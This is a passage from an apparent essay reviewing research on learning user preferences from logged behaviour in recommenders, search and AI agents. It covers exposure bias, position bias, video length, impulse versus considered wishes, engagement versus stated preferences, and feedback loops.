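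A new recommender can deal with items that the old one never showed in three ways. It can choose only items that the old one sometimes showed, fill the gaps with guesses based on similar items, or limit how often it chooses unseen items. A comparison of the three found the last particularly effective. But only guessing produces an estimate of how much people would like an unseen item, and that estimate depends on the item resembling ones they have seen.

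The more direct solution is to show people some items at random. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For two weeks, the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds millions of times without their knowledge and recorded 12 kinds of response. If every video has the same chance of being shown to every user, the analyst can compare the videos' view rates without estimating propensities. Randomization removes the bias from who was shown which videos, but a video's position on the screen and its length can still affect the response.

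### Position on the screen

A search result far down the page is available but hard to reach, much like a distant fishing ground. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) model a click as two events. The person first looks at the result, which depends only on its position, and then decides to click, which depends on its relevance. Suppose people always look at the top result but look at the fifth in only 20% of searches. If they click the top result in 30% of searches and the fifth in 12%, they click the top result 30% of the times they look at it and the fifth 60%.

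A search engine can find out how often people look at each position by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. If a result gets clicks in 30% of searches at the top and 6% in fifth place, people look at fifth place 20% as often, because the result is the same in both positions. Joachims and colleagues did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with results as low as 21st. They estimated that people looked at the least noticed position about 12% as often as the top one.

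In their simulations, more clicks hardly improved a ranking method that ignored position. With enough clicks, the weighted method came close to one that had learned from complete expert ratings. With few clicks, however, the method that ignored position did better, because large weights made the weighted method unstable.

The model also assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. But people may click the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best one first. If that trust adds more clicks to poor results than to good ones, a single correction for each position will not be enough.

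If results never swap positions, the analyst may be unable to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study a popular kind of model in which the log odds of a click are the sum of a position effect and a relevance score. Suppose result A is always first and gets clicks 50% of the time, while result B is always second and gets them 27% of the time. Their log odds are 0 and about −1. Position, relevance or any mixture of the two could explain the difference. If B is then sometimes shown first and gets clicks 38% of the time there, its log odds in that position are about −0.5, so position and relevance each explain half of the difference.

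Hager and colleagues show that a chain of shared results linking all the positions is enough, so not every result has to appear in every position. This is much like the chain of moves that has to link all the states before an analyst can recover a state-only reward. Similar results in different positions can also link those positions, provided relevance changes smoothly with the results' features.

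A good search engine may provide few such links because it consistently puts the best results first. Earlier studies had found that these models ranked results less well when they learned from clicks on a better search engine's results. Hager and colleagues find that the search engine's choices introduce no bias if the model describes clicks correctly. If it doesn't, and its errors are related to where the search engine places results, those choices can make the bias worse.

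### Videos that end too soon

On video apps, the time people spend watching also depends on how long the video is. Suppose someone watches all of a 20-second clip and the first minute of a five-minute video. They spend three times as long on the video but finish only 20% of it. Neither measure shows which they liked more, because the clip ended before they chose to stop watching.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, write this as

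recorded time = the smaller of wanted time and video length,

where wanted time is how long the person would watch if the video were long enough. The minute spent on the longer video is its wanted time, but for the clip, we know only that the wanted time is at least 20 seconds.

Many corrections divide watch time by video length, or compare it with watch times for other videos of similar length. Both methods treat every completed video as a sign of the highest interest. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, Zhao and colleagues found that people who finished a longer video were more likely to like or forward it than people who finished a short one, so finishing a short video seems to be weaker evidence of interest. People also replayed short videos more often, which suggests that some wanted more than the video offered, although automatic replay could produce the same pattern.

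To infer interest from wanted time, Zhao and colleagues assume that each extra second is less enjoyable than the last but takes the same time and attention. The viewer stops when the enjoyment is no longer worth the time and attention, like a vole that leaves a bottle of seeds when searching is no longer worth the effort. Two people with the same interest will therefore stop at different times if one is in a hurry. The model also assumes that people stop when stopping is best for them.

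### Impulses and considered wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people's choices do not always reveal what they want. In their example, someone who has eaten nearly all the crisps at a party may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away. If they are right, even a log corrected for exposure, position and video length could be a misleading guide to preference.

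In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of doing something else. The impulsive side cares only about the latest item. With probability p, that item is tempting enough that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the user opens the app at all, the average session length and net benefit are

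length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the items the user then views on impulse. The table gives results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
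| More temptation | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Most temptation the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A session of eight items can be worth 8 or 2 to the user, and its length does not show which. If a company can change only how tempting its feed is (p), the feed that produces the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. If it were any more tempting, the user would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. Someone trying to help birds can create an ecological trap in the same way.

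The formulas also suggest that raising W, the value of the alternative, could distinguish the two eight-item feeds. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so users of the tempting feed will stay away once W exceeds 1.25, while users of the feed with more lasting interest will keep coming until W reaches 2. Raising W is like adding weight to a mink's door. However, real people may open an app out of habit, in which case their visits would also reflect impulse.

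The researchers openly choose to treat the reflective side as the source of a person's real preferences. Defining preference as what an agent would choose under equal conditions does not settle which side should choose.

### Comparing a feed with what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. The site's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets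 like each one.

Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the political group the tweet's author opposed (by 0.24).

These differences are small. They suggest that engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, but they don't show that people disliked the feed as a whole. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each feed at only one moment.

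Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have led to different results.

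Stated and revealed preferences can both be hard to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide a budget of coins among types of content. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type one coin or none. This measure could identify people who act against their wishes, but it could also include someone who was curious about one post and didn't want more like it.

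### The case for engagement

Companies have reasons to rely on behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In 2020 experiments, switching users to a chronological feed for three months reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If returning to an app is a considered choice, these results are evidence that people prefer the ranked feed. But the ranked feeds also used measures of quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

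Surveys have their own biases. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and they seldom rate anything below four on a five-point scale. Companies can ask about only a few posts, so they have to predict most answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained about 4% of the variation. One advantage of surveys is that a company can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users often produces most of the engagement.

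Tracking behaviour for longer can reduce the conflict. When Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. When YouTube demoted sensationalist videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow within three months. A company that judged either change by the first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what kept people coming back.

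Asking can also provide information that a log lacks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts. Of the 26,020 forecasts they made, 551 came before a rating that the researchers could use. Those forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the forecasts to all the information the recommenders used reduced the squared error by 26%.

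The forecasts were less impressive at ranking films for the same person. They put pairs of films in the right order 72% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 64% to 67% of the trained recommenders. The results also come from the small share of films that people went on to watch and rate. Forecasts were almost as accurate for films that members had rated years before and forgotten, so the accuracy probably doesn't come mainly from forecasts influencing later ratings. Since a rating is a statement, the study shows that people can predict what they will say about a film, which may differ from how much they benefit from watching it.

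### Logs of chatbots and AI agents

The length of a chatbot conversation is even harder to interpret than watch time. Someone may send ten messages because the answers are useful or because the earlier ones were wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of satisfaction in what people write.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed the sentiment of prompts that 372 professional developers sent to an AI assistant. They found a signal in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the rate at which developers gave explicit feedback. In the other 92%, the developer may have been satisfied or given up. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tries to identify people who continue a conversation while dissatisfied. One of its prompts tells a language model to label a message as dissatisfied if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", even if they don't say so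 explicitly. This should catch some users who are frustrated but polite, but it will probably also mislabel some who are contented.

Even reading someone's reaction correctly may not help an assistant improve. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the content of people's follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, to train language models. This improved the models' answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

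*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) turns clicks, scrolls and typing into written statements about a user's preferences and intentions. It assumes that the user acts rationally given the options they perceive, so it could mistake an accidental click for a sign of what they want. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a test for AI agents that browse the web for someone, shows why counting clicks is not enough. One of its users often clicks both "Mystery" and "Ratings>6.0" on a film site, and the counts do not show which preference matters for a new request. Choosing the most frequent value worked well, with accuracies of 86.0% and 77.6%, only when the researchers specified the type of preference.

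*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) makes the task harder by adding uninformative or misleading actions, about 20% of the total, to histories that average 2,093 events per user. The researchers know which actions these are because they created them. Nobody has such labels for a real log, where the share could be higher or lower than 20%.

When an AI agent does the browsing, its log also reflects the user's instructions, the developer's limits on its tools and the results of its earlier searches. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) studies more than 14 million real search requests from such agents and measures how far their behaviour can be traced to text they had already retrieved. An agent may search for the same product ten times because it is following up on what it found or because it has found nothing useful, and neither reason would show that the agent or its user likes the product.

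### When the log shapes the next feed

An animal's track usually has little effect on the landscape, but a recommender that learns from a log changes what people can choose next. Suppose the service with films X and Y gives all 1,000 of its weekly showings to whichever film had more views. X had 90 views to Y's 30, so the next week X gets every showing and about 100 views. Y gets no showings, so the service never discovers that people are three times as likely to watch Y when shown it as they are to watch X.

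If the service instead divides the showings in proportion to the previous week's views, X gets 750 and Y gets 250. Each then gets 75 views, so the next split is 500 to 500, and the one after that is 250 to 750. This corrects the service's mistake, but the shift continues, and after a few more weeks the service hardly shows X at all, even though people would still watch it 10% of the times it was shown.

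Suppose a service shows film X 900 times and another film 100 times. If people like the films equally and watch each on 20% of showings, X gets 180 views and the other film gets 20. The service then repeats the same split every week, and each new log seems to confirm that X is nine times as popular. Similarly, managers kept bison in forests partly because records showed them living there.

This can happen with features as well as individual items. Zhan (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, warns that a system trained to increase watch time tends to favour long videos. Its log then contains more long videos, and training on that log can strengthen the tendency regardless of what people want to watch.

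Feedback can make people's choices more or less alike, depending on the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers who followed recommendations to different degrees. Two of the six recommenders made shoppers' purchases much more similar, and two made them moderately more similar. The other two made them less similar when shoppers relied heavily on recommendations. Because the shoppers were simulated, the results show what the algorithms can do but don't measure how large the effects are in real shops.

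A small amount of random exposure can keep a service from getting stuck on one option. Suppose it knows that people watch Y more often than X, but picks between them at random for 50 of its 1,000 weekly showings. It can expect 295 views, compared with 300 if it showed only Y, but it keeps learning about X and will notice if people's tastes change.

Random exposure does not remove the effects of earlier recommendations on people or on the supply of content. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so the algorithm gradually changes even the chronological feed used for comparison in their study. Writers may also produce more of what the algorithm promotes. A random sample taken after years of such feedback would measure how people now respond to existing content, but it could not show what they would have preferred without the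 recommender.
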